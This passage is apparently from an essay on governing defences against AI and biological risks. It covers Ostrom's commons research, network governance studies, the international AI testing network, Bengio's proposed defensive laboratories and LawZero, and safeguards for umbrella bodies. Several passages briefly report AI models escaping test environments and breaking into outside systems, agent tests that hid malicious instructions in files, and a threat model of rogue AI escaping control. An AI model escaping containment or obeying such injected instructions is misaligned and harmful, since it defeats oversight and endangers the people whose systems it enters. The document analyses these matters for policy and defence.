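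If that proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. To keep working, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt an ally or an army.

This is a central control, even though three bodies would share it, because any one of them could stop all the chips. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, the chance of a needless worldwide shutdown would be about 6% per year. Defenders who relied on the same chips would also lose their tools. Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralisation, but he would accept a common switch for this one emergency. He regards it as a way to gain time, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run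 on a laptop five years later.

### What holds a network together

The five outbreak-detection groups from the earlier example could coordinate without a director. They could share a norm of reporting any strange signal within a day, and use an open standard for their data, such as a common file format. A scientist who advised both the wastewater laboratory and the hospital chain could help each understand the other. The groups could also send one another disguised test samples to see who was paying attention.

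These arrangements depend on the groups expecting to deal with one another again. Suppose sharing warnings costs the airport company and the hospital chain $1 million a year each, and each gains $3 million a year from the other's warnings. Each is $2 million a year better off while they both share. A group that secretly stops sharing is another $1 million a year better off until the other notices and stops too.

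If a group's partner would notice dishonesty after one year, the group does better by being honest as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance each year that the relationship will continue. If the partner would take five years to notice, that chance has to be at least 80%. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible between groups that are less sure they will keep working together. It helps less with an AI company that expects to pull permanently ahead of its rivals, because such a company has little to lose if they stop cooperating with it later.

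### Ostrom's conditions for success

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people look after shared resources without a distant authority. One example in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village with a common summer pasture. A 1517 rule forbade villagers from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

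Other communities failed, including those fishing near Bodrum in Turkey, where groups with different boats and interests competed for the same fish and had no good way to agree on limits or settle disputes. Ostrom compared many such cases and identified eight conditions that the long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's conditions.

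| Ostrom's condition | How far defensive work meets it |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who belongs and what they share | Well for a club of DNA suppliers; badly for AI models that anyone can download |
| Rules suit local circumstances | Possible, if small laboratories get simpler checks |
| People bound by the rules can help change them | Common in industry groups, but the public has no vote |
| Members can see whether others comply | Possible with disguised DNA orders; hard when a company trains a model in private |
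| Penalties start small and increase | Rare, since many groups can only complain or expel |
| Disputes get a quick, cheap hearing | Rare, for example when a company refuses someone access to a model |
| Governments let the group make its own rules | Partly, though competition and export laws leave companies unsure |
| In large systems, small groups fit inside larger ones | Partly, as national AI institutes belong to an international network |

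Small first penalties make sense in Törbel, where one extra cow does little damage, but less sense for a laboratory whose first serious mistake could start a pandemic. Ostrom's villagers also had decades to learn from small failures, a chance biological defenders rarely get.

Experiments suggest how much each condition contributes. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had students draw on a shared resource for money. Without communication, groups in one version earned about a fifth of the possible gains. Groups that could talk repeatedly earned nearly three-quarters, and groups that also chose their own system of fines earned about 90% after paying the fines. No outsider had to enforce anything, but everyone could see the total their group had taken.

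Polycentric governance means that several independent centres of decision, which can differ in size, adjust to one another. Ostrom did not think that smaller centres were always better. In studies of American policing, she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments generally patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that crime laboratories and radio dispatch worked better on a larger scale. A similar division might suit biological defence, with many local groups collecting samples and a few large laboratories analysing the difficult ones.

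Her *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) extended the idea to climate change, arguing that cities and countries could usefully cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty. It also acknowledged that polluters could move elsewhere and that some places would free-ride. Those weaknesses matter more for weakest-link goods, such as DNA screening, than for emissions cuts, where each cut adds to the total.

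### Four mental health networks

Ostrom's cases mostly involve people who share a resource. Provan and Milward (1995), in *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, studied separate agencies that serve the same people, which is closer to defensive work. They compared services for adults with severe mental illness in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. They judged the results by asking clients, families and case managers how the clients were doing.

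Providence had the best results and Tucson the worst. Providence's agencies coordinated mainly through one core agency, which also provided services and received its money directly from the state. Networks with many links among the ordinary agencies did not have better results. The study supports having a lead organisation rather than a network in which everybody coordinates with everybody.

A comparison of four cities cannot establish that the core agency caused the difference, because the cities also differed in funding, in how directly the state controlled the system, and in stability. Tucson had recently reorganised its services, which could have hurt clients whatever form the new network took.

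A follow-up study makes the case for a core agency less clear. In *Networks Within Networks*, Provan and Sebastian (1998) re-examined three of the cities and found that results depended on small groups of agencies with overlapping links, such as both referring clients to one another and planning their care together. The level of connection across the whole network was a poor guide to results. For DNA screening, this suggests that close cooperation among a few suppliers, a maker of screening tools and the police could be more useful than a large annual meeting.

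Close cooperation is also hard to extend to many members. Suppose each organisation has time for close, trusting relations with five others. Every pair can have such a relationship in a group of six, but only about 26% of pairs can in a group of 20, and about 5% in a group of 100. This problem underlies Provan and Kenis's rough limit of six to eight organisations for shared governance. As a network grows, they expect members either to spend more time in meetings or to leave the work to a committed few, who become exhausted. They predict that such a network will tend to adopt a lead organisation or an umbrella body and will seldom change back.

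### How much researchers should tell one another

A network also has to decide how quickly research results should spread. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a reason to doubt that faster is better.

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Using the old method teaches them nothing about the new one, so if a few unlucky results convince everyone that the new method is worse, nobody tests it again and the mistake becomes permanent.

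Zollman compared a group in which everyone sees everyone's results with a ring in which each researcher sees only two neighbours'. The fully connected group settled on an answer faster, but the ring was more likely to settle on the right one. Unlucky results spread slowly around the ring, so some researchers kept testing a new method long enough to discover that it was better.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a new way to detect engineered viruses works 60% of the time and the old way 50%. A team that tries the new method on ten samples has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If every other team hears about a result like that and gives up on it, the field loses a better method. If two teams run the same test without hearing from each other, the chance that both get such a bad result is under 3%.

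In 1954 a study of stomach samples from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel prize for it. Zollman uses the case in a 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, to argue that a field benefits if some people hold on to an unpopular idea for a while.

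In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested how general the result was by varying the number of researchers, the amount of data collected in each round and the difference between the two methods. Sparse connections helped only when the group was small, the methods were nearly equal and data were scarce. Otherwise, the connected groups were about as reliable and faster, because misleading results are rarer with more data or a larger difference between the methods. In the virus-detection example, a team testing 100 samples would have less than a 2% chance of getting fewer than 50 successes. If the new method worked 90% of the time, even ten samples would mislead a team only about once in 7,000 tries.

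Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on whether better-connected groups solve problems better. In Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), groups searched a virtual landscape for oil, and the better-connected groups did better even though the problem was complex. In Derex and Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), groups tried to invent a remedy for a virtual virus, and the partly connected groups found better remedies. Preserving different approaches may help more when a task, like the second one, involves combining several discoveries.

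The case for delaying the exchange of results applies to early research on hard problems, such as an unproven kind of vaccine. It does not justify delaying an outbreak warning or hiding a software flaw from people who could repair it. A network could circulate safety warnings immediately but ask a few teams to finish their first trials before comparing results.

### The network of AI institutes

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched a network of government AI institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), its members planned their first meeting for that November in San Francisco. The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. No member can give orders to the others, and the network is slightly larger than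 Provan and Kenis recommend for a group that governs itself.

Their most practical work has been joint testing. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how members tested a model on two software platforms to find out how differences in method affected the results. The third exercise concerned AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

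The Singapore part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Some were direct requests for an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read for an innocent purpose. The members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and human reviewers checked the verdicts of the two AI models used as judges. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks of its own. A single national institute would have struggled to find native speakers of Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi who could also judge an AI agent's behaviour.

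The exercise was meant to improve testing methods. The main description of the fraud and leak tests labels the models only as A, B, C and D, so a hospital could not use it to choose a safer product. Nine of the ten members took part, and the United States was not listed among them.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained active. Its institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting and promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026).

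According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members afterwards agreed that evaluators should state their aims in advance, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and test models in different languages. They left five questions open, including what evaluators should keep secret and whether every test should start from a theory of how harm might occur. By July 2026 individual institutes had published their own answers to three of these. Canada's institute, for example, recommended being open about methods but keeping dangerous biological data secret, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

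The network finished its first joint guide that month. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) explains how outside evaluators should choose, run and debug tests that software marks automatically. Much of it concerns elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can really do. If one institute asks a model a bare question and another spends days improving the prompt, they could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

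The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risks, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for agents. It also does not explain how to interpret results, which was the main difficulty when American officials disagreed about Anthropic's Fable. After two years, the members had agreed on how to run one kind of test, but not on what result should stop a release. They plan to work on agents next.

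Some scientists want more than voluntary cooperation. On 13 October 2026 about 400 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that are good at hacking, and to keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the letter followed cases in which models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. It came a month after six large companies signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. A few days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

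Governments responded with another voluntary text, a call for independent tests and better incident reporting that France announced in November. Seven companies joined, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The text includes a promise to publish a directory of non-sensitive test results, which could help members monitor one another if companies send their results.

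### The AIxBio Global Forum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) first convened the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024 to deal with biological risks from AI. The forum's more than 25 members take part as experts rather than as representatives bound by a treaty. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists people from Google DeepMind, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, CEPI, RAND, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, China's Concordia AI and Tianjin University, and institutions in India, Jordan and Nigeria.

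The Forum is an example of overlapping membership. Someone from IBBIS can discuss its DNA-screening tool there with a supplier that might use it, a funder that might pay for it and an AI developer whose models might help someone evade it. Unlike the AI institutes' network, the Forum also includes Chinese experts. But many of these organisations already meet elsewhere and may share the same blind spots.

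The Forum has two working groups, one on AI tools for designing biological molecules and one on spotting and testing new risks. In 2025, more than 35 experts signed a statement the Forum had helped develop, asking governments, companies and funders to act. Two surveys of new AI capabilities followed in 2026, and the second found that progress was outpacing the rules. These documents may be useful to busy officials, but the Forum has not published a safeguard that all its members have agreed to adopt.

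NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* compares seven existing organisations and finds that most can bring people together but do not set standards. The United Nations aviation agency does, but typically takes about two years to set one. The paper considers making the Forum part of a UN agency, joining it to an existing AI partnership, or keeping it independent. It judges that countries are unlikely to agree on a new UN body and suggests starting with whichever governments are willing.

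NTI wanted the Forum to become independent, with its own staff, within two to three years, but still presents it as one of its own projects. Whatever the Forum's structure, members also have reasons to withhold details of safeguards. Explaining exactly how a safeguard works can help someone defeat it, and companies may regard the details as trade secrets. An open international forum is therefore well suited to agreeing that safeguards are necessary, but not to designing them in detail.

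### Britain's National Biosecurity Centres

Britain's Network of National Biosecurity Centres links three public agencies that work on human health, animal and plant health, and defence science. Each keeps its own job and laboratories. The network is much tighter than the other two because one government owns and funds all its members. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes the aim as strengthening and formalising cooperation that already exists.

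The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports an announced investment of more than £1.83 billion: £1 billion at Weybridge, £580 million at Porton Down and £250 million at Harwell during the current parliament. Most of it has yet to produce anything. The first new facilities at Weybridge should open from 2027, and the full centre is not due until 2034. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work with the agencies at these three sites, may therefore be running long before the buildings are finished.

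Work on sharing information has moved faster. Fourteen departments and agencies now use a Biothreats Radar, which combines government data with public reports of disease in people, animals and plants. Officials tested it in a national pandemic exercise and then used it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. The government has also built a searchable catalogue of 49 important pathogen datasets and plans to add more than 70 others.

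Analysts can use the catalogue to see what data exist, then request access through a separate service. This lets agencies keep control of their records while others find out what they hold. But the catalogue includes only what its contributors list, and private veterinary laboratories still hold data on drug-resistant infections that the government does not receive. Officials are negotiating agreements to obtain them. All these reports come from the government, so an independent review of how the Radar performed in the hantavirus outbreak would be valuable.

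Common ownership probably explains much of this progress. Ministers can intervene when one of the three agencies refuses to share data, but nobody has that power over the ten AI institutes or the members of the AIxBio Forum.

### More than a hundred institutions

These networks are a small part of international AI governance. *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, maps more than a hundred institutions involved in it. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge. According to a summary of the findings by Guey and colleagues, the institutions are concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function.

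The lack of a hierarchy fits Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance, but the weak division of labour does not fit her findings on policing, where different jobs suited organisations of different sizes. If many bodies write principles and few investigate incidents, adding another that writes principles achieves little. The concentration in Europe is also a problem, because most leading AI companies are elsewhere. A mapping of institutions also cannot show how well they work, since active and dormant networks each count once.

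Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that merging these efforts would be premature, because AI is changing quickly and no single body has the knowledge or resources to govern it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that international coordination can reduce experiments with different rules. But these experiments are useful only if someone compares the results. Suppose ten countries try different rules for testing AI agents, and each defines a serious incident differently. A country that reports 5 incidents may have better rules than one that reports 50, or it may define incidents more narrowly. The countries could keep their own rules and still agree on one definition and one public register.

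## What an umbrella body could cover and how to limit its powers

Countries can share a definition or a register with little more than an agreement. Building AI systems that can defend people against other AI systems would take laboratories, computers and a lot of money. Bengio argues in a 2023 essay that it would also take an umbrella organisation.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio worries about rogue AI systems, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. He wants regulation, but expects some countries to have weak rules, some companies and armed forces to cut corners, and terrorists to ignore the rules. He therefore thinks humanity also needs to build defensive AI systems more capable than the rogue ones, as a plan B.

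Non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do this work. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. The laboratories' only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, and their rules would forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. If they discovered something safe and useful, for example in medicine, they would pass it on to universities or companies.

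The umbrella organisation would set rules and safety standards for all the laboratories, and might pool their computing power and part of their funding. It would also work with a separate body representing every country, including dictatorships, because some safety methods should be used everywhere. Bengio wants a link to the United Nations so that a few rich countries do not end up with all the power.

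He wants independent laboratories because he distrusts the obvious owners. Investors would push a company to expand, and AI systems that cannot act on their own are safer but have fewer commercial uses. A government might use the technology against other countries or its political opponents. One strong authority over all the laboratories would be a single point of failure. A laboratory that relied on its own government for money might not stay independent for long, which is one reason for an umbrella body. If several democracies negotiate the funding together, they can rule out using the technology against other countries or political opponents and create a body to enforce the agreement.

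Bengio expects that if one laboratory creates a rogue AI, or one democracy collapses, the others will have AI systems good enough to maintain a balance. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one does is 9.6% a year, almost five times the risk with one laboratory, but the chance that three or more do is less than 0.01%. Five laboratories are therefore safer than one if four good AI systems can stop a rogue one, but much more dangerous if a single rogue system could do irreversible harm before the others reacted.

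The laboratories would also have to share their discoveries to stay roughly equal, so a thief who broke into the least secure one might get everybody's work. If common standards led them all to build on the same faulty method, their AI systems could fail in the same way. The umbrella organisation could reduce both dangers by circulating warnings and test results while letting each laboratory keep some methods to itself. The laboratories would then be less equal, and less able to make up for one another's failures.

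Countries outside the network might see it as a threat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that if one state had a national AI project, others might fear for their security and sovereignty. A group of democracies with secret laboratories could cause the same fear in China, even if the group promised not to seek dominance.

### Secret research and public accountability

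Bengio wants the laboratories to keep secret any advance that makes AI more capable. He also wants them to hide their defensive methods, because a criminal or a rogue AI that read about these could find ways round them. Yet he argues in the same essay that democracies make safer decisions than dictatorships because they have checks and balances, and these work badly when voters, journalists and most scientists cannot see what is happening. He also warns that if only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories could become dangerously powerful.

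Secrecy could make the defences worse, too. In 1998 the American government published 15 candidate designs for a new encryption standard and invited cryptographers everywhere to attack them before it chose one. A secret laboratory would have only its own staff and a few trusted partners to find its mistakes. But publishing may be riskier for a defensive AI than for encryption. A good encryption design stays secure when attackers know how it works, whereas someone who knew how a defensive AI recognised attacks could disguise an attack to evade it.

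The public could check a lot about the laboratories without knowing their methods. The umbrella organisation could publish each laboratory's budget, funders, rules and number of serious incidents, while inspectors with security clearances from several countries examined the research. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, Bengio similarly said AI developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, and should report all security incidents. His own laboratories should meet the same requirements. Inspectors would be hard to find, though, because many people who understood the research would already work for the laboratories.

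Some researchers doubt that the threat justifies these measures. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign their October letter asking for an international body. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, he blames recent incidents on engineering failures, not on existential risks. If he is right, better containment would probably be enough, with little need for secret laboratories.

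### What exists so far

In his December 2025 essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio argues that the world should manage the most advanced AI as a global public good. He describes three kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors causing chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and rogue AI systems escaping control. Reducing the first can increase the second, because keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists leaves it in fewer hands.

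By April 2026, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Bengio thought a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than humans losing control of AI. He wanted a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, that would develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others.

Bengio's priorities changed partly because he now sees a way to prevent an accidental loss of control. LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. It would have no goals of its own, but it could estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm. Bengio told Wiblin he would publish the mathematics so others could check it, a more open approach than his 2023 plan. Critics doubt that the method would work so well in practice and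 think it may arrive too late to matter.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, about half each. LawZero had previously raised about $35 million from philanthropists.

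LawZero is a single laboratory rather than a network, and either of its two main sponsors, Canada and Germany, could badly damage it by withdrawing. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. But the ministers who announced the funding talked about national sovereignty, and one also mentioned jobs. Wanting to rely less on foreign AI is different from seeking dominance, but it is still the kind of national interest Bengio hoped to keep out. The funding is also much too small for the job he described in 2023. A Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars, so LawZero could not yet match a rogue system built on one of them.

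No such umbrella organisation exists. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership among countries other than the two AI superpowers, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that advisers and officials discussed a similar coalition in Ottawa in June 2026, but that one of them thought "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. In September, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026).

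IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* discusses a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. The commentary, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, argues that governments should first decide what the agency needs to do, and then give it the experts and budget for that work. It notes that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Deciding on the job first seems sensible, and a body for defensive work would have to decide early whether its job included disease.

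### Whether AI and disease belong together

AI is already part of the biological threat. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, brought together more than 50 experts in Washington to discuss how the two fields assess danger. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants thought general chatbots might let more people attempt harmful work, while specialised design tools might let skilled people do greater harm. A body that studied only AI models or only laboratories could miss part of the threat, such as a careless DNA supplier in the first case or a dangerous model in the second.

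Participants also thought that divided responsibility had held back work on risks that involve both AI and biology. One background paper raises the question of who should regulate an AI that can design DNA. A government could treat it as a weapon subject to export controls, as ordinary software or as a public health matter. Few people keep up with both fields, and two separate bodies would compete to hire them.

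The same donors already pay for both kinds of work. Coefficient Giving funds both biosecurity and LawZero, and the Future of Life Institute has supported LawZero and helped pay for the roundtable. A joint body could give such donors one set of accounts to check. Some emergency skills overlap too, since an outbreak and a large cyberattack both require people who can sign contracts overnight and move staff between cities.

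But the roundtable also gives reasons to keep the fields apart. Experts in each field disagree about its risks. Some AI experts expect human-level AI to end humanity, while others welcome the technology. Some biosecurity experts think biological weapons are inevitable, while others think they remain very hard to make. A joint board would have to settle both disagreements before dividing its budget.

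The evidence also differs. Testers can put thousands of questions to an AI model in a day, but biological experiments are slow, their results vary with local conditions, and much of the skill comes only from practice. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Early in 2024, RAND and OpenAI found that chatbots gave would-be attackers little or no help. In May 2025, Anthropic added precautions to a new model because its knowledge of biological weapons had improved. A biologist used to long trials and an engineer whose product changes every few months could easily disagree about when they know enough to act.

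Governments would also struggle to decide whom to send. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. On a joint board, a chief medical officer from one country might sit with a technology minister from another, and neither could make commitments for their government on the other's subject.

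Secrecy would be another source of conflict. Software companies usually announce a flaw after they have repaired it, so they may need to keep it secret for only a few months. Human immune systems can't be updated like software, so a method for making a virus more dangerous may have to stay secret for decades. If one office handled both, it might publish biological information too readily or keep software flaws secret for too long.

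On balance, two umbrella organisations with a small joint unit look better than one. The joint unit could deal with biological design tools, DNA screening and attackers who use AI to plan outbreaks, while bird flu and attacks on hospital computers stayed with the specialists. One of the Federation of American Scientists' options is similar: the American government would consolidate and coordinate its responsibilities where AI and biological risks overlap. The two organisations would sometimes argue over which should handle a case, so the joint unit should be able to accept any warning and pass it on.

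### The Department of Homeland Security

The United States tried a much larger combination after the attacks of September 2001. A 2002 law moved 22 agencies and about 180,000 staff, including the Coast Guard, border officials and the disaster agency, FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Although the department is a single agency rather than an umbrella organisation, it shows how long it can take to combine different jobs.

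The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. The department did not get a clean audit opinion on all its accounts until 2013. GAO narrowed its concerns over time, but its 2025 list still included the department's computer and financial systems. The audits kept Congress informed about the problems for more than 20 years, though they did not lead to quick repairs.

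The merger also left FEMA in a department created mainly to fight terrorism. FEMA no longer reported directly to the president and lost much of its responsibility for preparing for disasters, and its response to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 was slow and confused. The merger was only one cause, since the storm was exceptionally destructive and state and local officials also made serious mistakes. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA back most of its preparedness work and limited the department's power to take it away again. A joint body for AI and disease could similarly neglect outbreaks after a frightening computer attack.

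The department left out the FBI and the CIA, although their failure to share information about the hijackers was part of the original coordination problem. In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the two agencies. Congress did not merge its own oversight of the department either, and the official inquiry into the attacks found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

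The department also took charge of BioWatch, a system meant to detect biological attacks on American cities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, natural microbes often set off false alarms, which undermined trust in it. Using one national design made it possible to cover many cities, but it also meant that they all had the same problem with false alarms.

### UNAIDS

UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, is much closer to an umbrella organisation. It began work in 1996 with six UN organisations and now has 11, including WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank. Each keeps its own board and budget. A secretariat coordinates their work on AIDS, collects data and campaigns for money and attention. Five representatives of non-governmental groups sit on the programme's board, but they cannot vote.

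Evaluators have generally rated its advocacy more highly than its management. The first major evaluation, in 2002, praised its advocacy but found weaker results inside countries. The second, in 2009, urged it to become more focused and accountable. In 2018 an outside panel found that its leaders had failed to deal properly with harassment and bullying, and its executive director left the following year. UN inspectors then pointed out that the board had no clear responsibility for overseeing the secretariat and that the director's job had no term limit.

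Annual deaths from AIDS have fallen by about 70% since 2004. UNAIDS deserves only part of the credit, because national governments, an American aid programme and the Global Fund paid for most of the treatment. But those funders used UNAIDS's estimates of infections and deaths to decide where to spend, and no single member organisation of UNAIDS had the same reason to produce them.

In 2025 American aid cuts left UNAIDS short of money, and it planned to eliminate more than half of the secretariat's jobs. That September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed closing the programme by the end of 2026 and moving its expertise to other parts of the UN. The programme's own plan was slower, with a further review in 2027. Lack of money has therefore shaped the timetable more than progress against the disease has. WHO and the other members kept their own staff and legal identities, so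 they can continue working on AIDS without the secretariat, whereas closing a single agency would leave no such members to continue its work.

### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American, that hosted about a dozen projects. The projects included the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. They had their own leaders and usually raised their own money, but legally they belonged to Effective Ventures. A new project could use the host's payroll, accountants and charitable status from its first day.

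This arrangement caused problems when FTX collapsed. Creditors had claims against the host as well as the projects that had spent FTX's money, and Britain's charity regulator opened an inquiry into the British charity. Two board members had worked with the FTX Future Fund and had to withdraw from decisions about FTX, which left fewer people to handle the crisis. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would help its projects become independent. Giving What We Can separated in 2024 and 80,000 Hours in 2025.

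Suppose ten projects have $5 million each, and one of them incurs a debt of $20 million. If they share a legal host, the debt could take 40% of everyone's money. If they are separate legal entities, only the indebted project loses its $5 million, but the projects need ten boards and ten sets of accounts. An umbrella organisation could still offer its members a shared payroll service, but it should not hold their reserves or become their legal owner.

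### Six safeguards

A narrow mandate would stop an umbrella organisation from taking on so many tasks that members could not do without it. The charter could list permitted activities and prohibited ones, such as building frontier AI models or controlling most of a field's grants. If a new threat fell outside the list, however, the body would have to wait for permission to act while the threat grew. Its managers could also expand its role without amending the charter. For example, a body allowed only to share warnings could become a standard-setter by sharing them only with DNA suppliers that adopted its preferred screening tool. Members should therefore be able to challenge a new activity before an arbitrator, and any emergency extension of the mandate should end after a few months.

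Having several funders, each with a capped share, would protect the body if one donor collapsed or became displeased with it. But a cap can force the body to refuse money that nobody else will replace. If one donor offers $60 million and the rest offer $40 million, a 25% cap lets the large donor give only $13.3 million, and the budget falls from $100 million to $53.3 million. Two governments each provide nearly half of LawZero's money, so both would exceed such a cap. A donor can also evade a cap by giving through other charities, or stay below it overall while paying for nearly all of one programme. The rule should count money by its original source and apply to each large programme separately.

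Members' right to leave gives the body a reason to listen to them, because it could lose their money and cooperation. But a departure can hurt the members who stay. After the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Large members can also use the threat of leaving to weaken rules that protect everyone.

A right to leave may be useless to a small member. If a laboratory gets $3 million a year in grants and model access through the umbrella, and a bad new rule costs it $1 million, it will stay and accept the rule. The body could deliberately increase this dependence by offering generous benefits that end when a member leaves. For the right to be usable, departing members should keep any grants already awarded and copies of their data, and should continue to receive urgent safety warnings. They would still have to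 keep other people's secrets.

An outside audit can uncover misspent money, conflicts of interest and exaggerated claims about secret threats. But it takes up staff time, and each additional auditor who sees secret files could leak them. Audits also miss problems. If 20 of 1,000 grants are improper and auditors examine 50 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one improper grant. If managers choose the 50 files, the chance may be close to zero. Managers can also accept every recommendation and carry out none. The members should appoint the auditors, who should choose their own samples and report publicly on which earlier recommendations the body has ignored.

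If the body had to publish its experts' dissents, governments would know that experts disagreed before it made its recommendation, and later investigators would have a record of who had warned of a mistake. During an outbreak, though, publishing a dispute over masks could confuse people, and a dissent about an AI model might reveal how to misuse it. The body could delay publishing sensitive dissents but show them immediately to inspectors with clearances. It could most easily evade the rule by appointing only experts who agree with it or whose salaries it pays, so members and outside scientific societies should choose some of the experts.

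Dissenters should not necessarily be able to block a decision. The OECD's working group on bribery approves its assessments of countries by what a commentary in IPS Journal calls "consensus minus one", so one country's objection does not stop an assessment. An umbrella organisation could use the same rule for reports on its members' safety and print any objection beside the finding.

An expiry date would force members to reconsider a body that might have become outdated or too powerful. But it can also end something useful by accident. The American programme that made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick renewal. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing this way, a body that needs renewing every five years has a 34% chance of lapsing at least once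 in four renewals. Staff may also leave as the date approaches, and companies may hesitate to share secrets with a body that could soon close.

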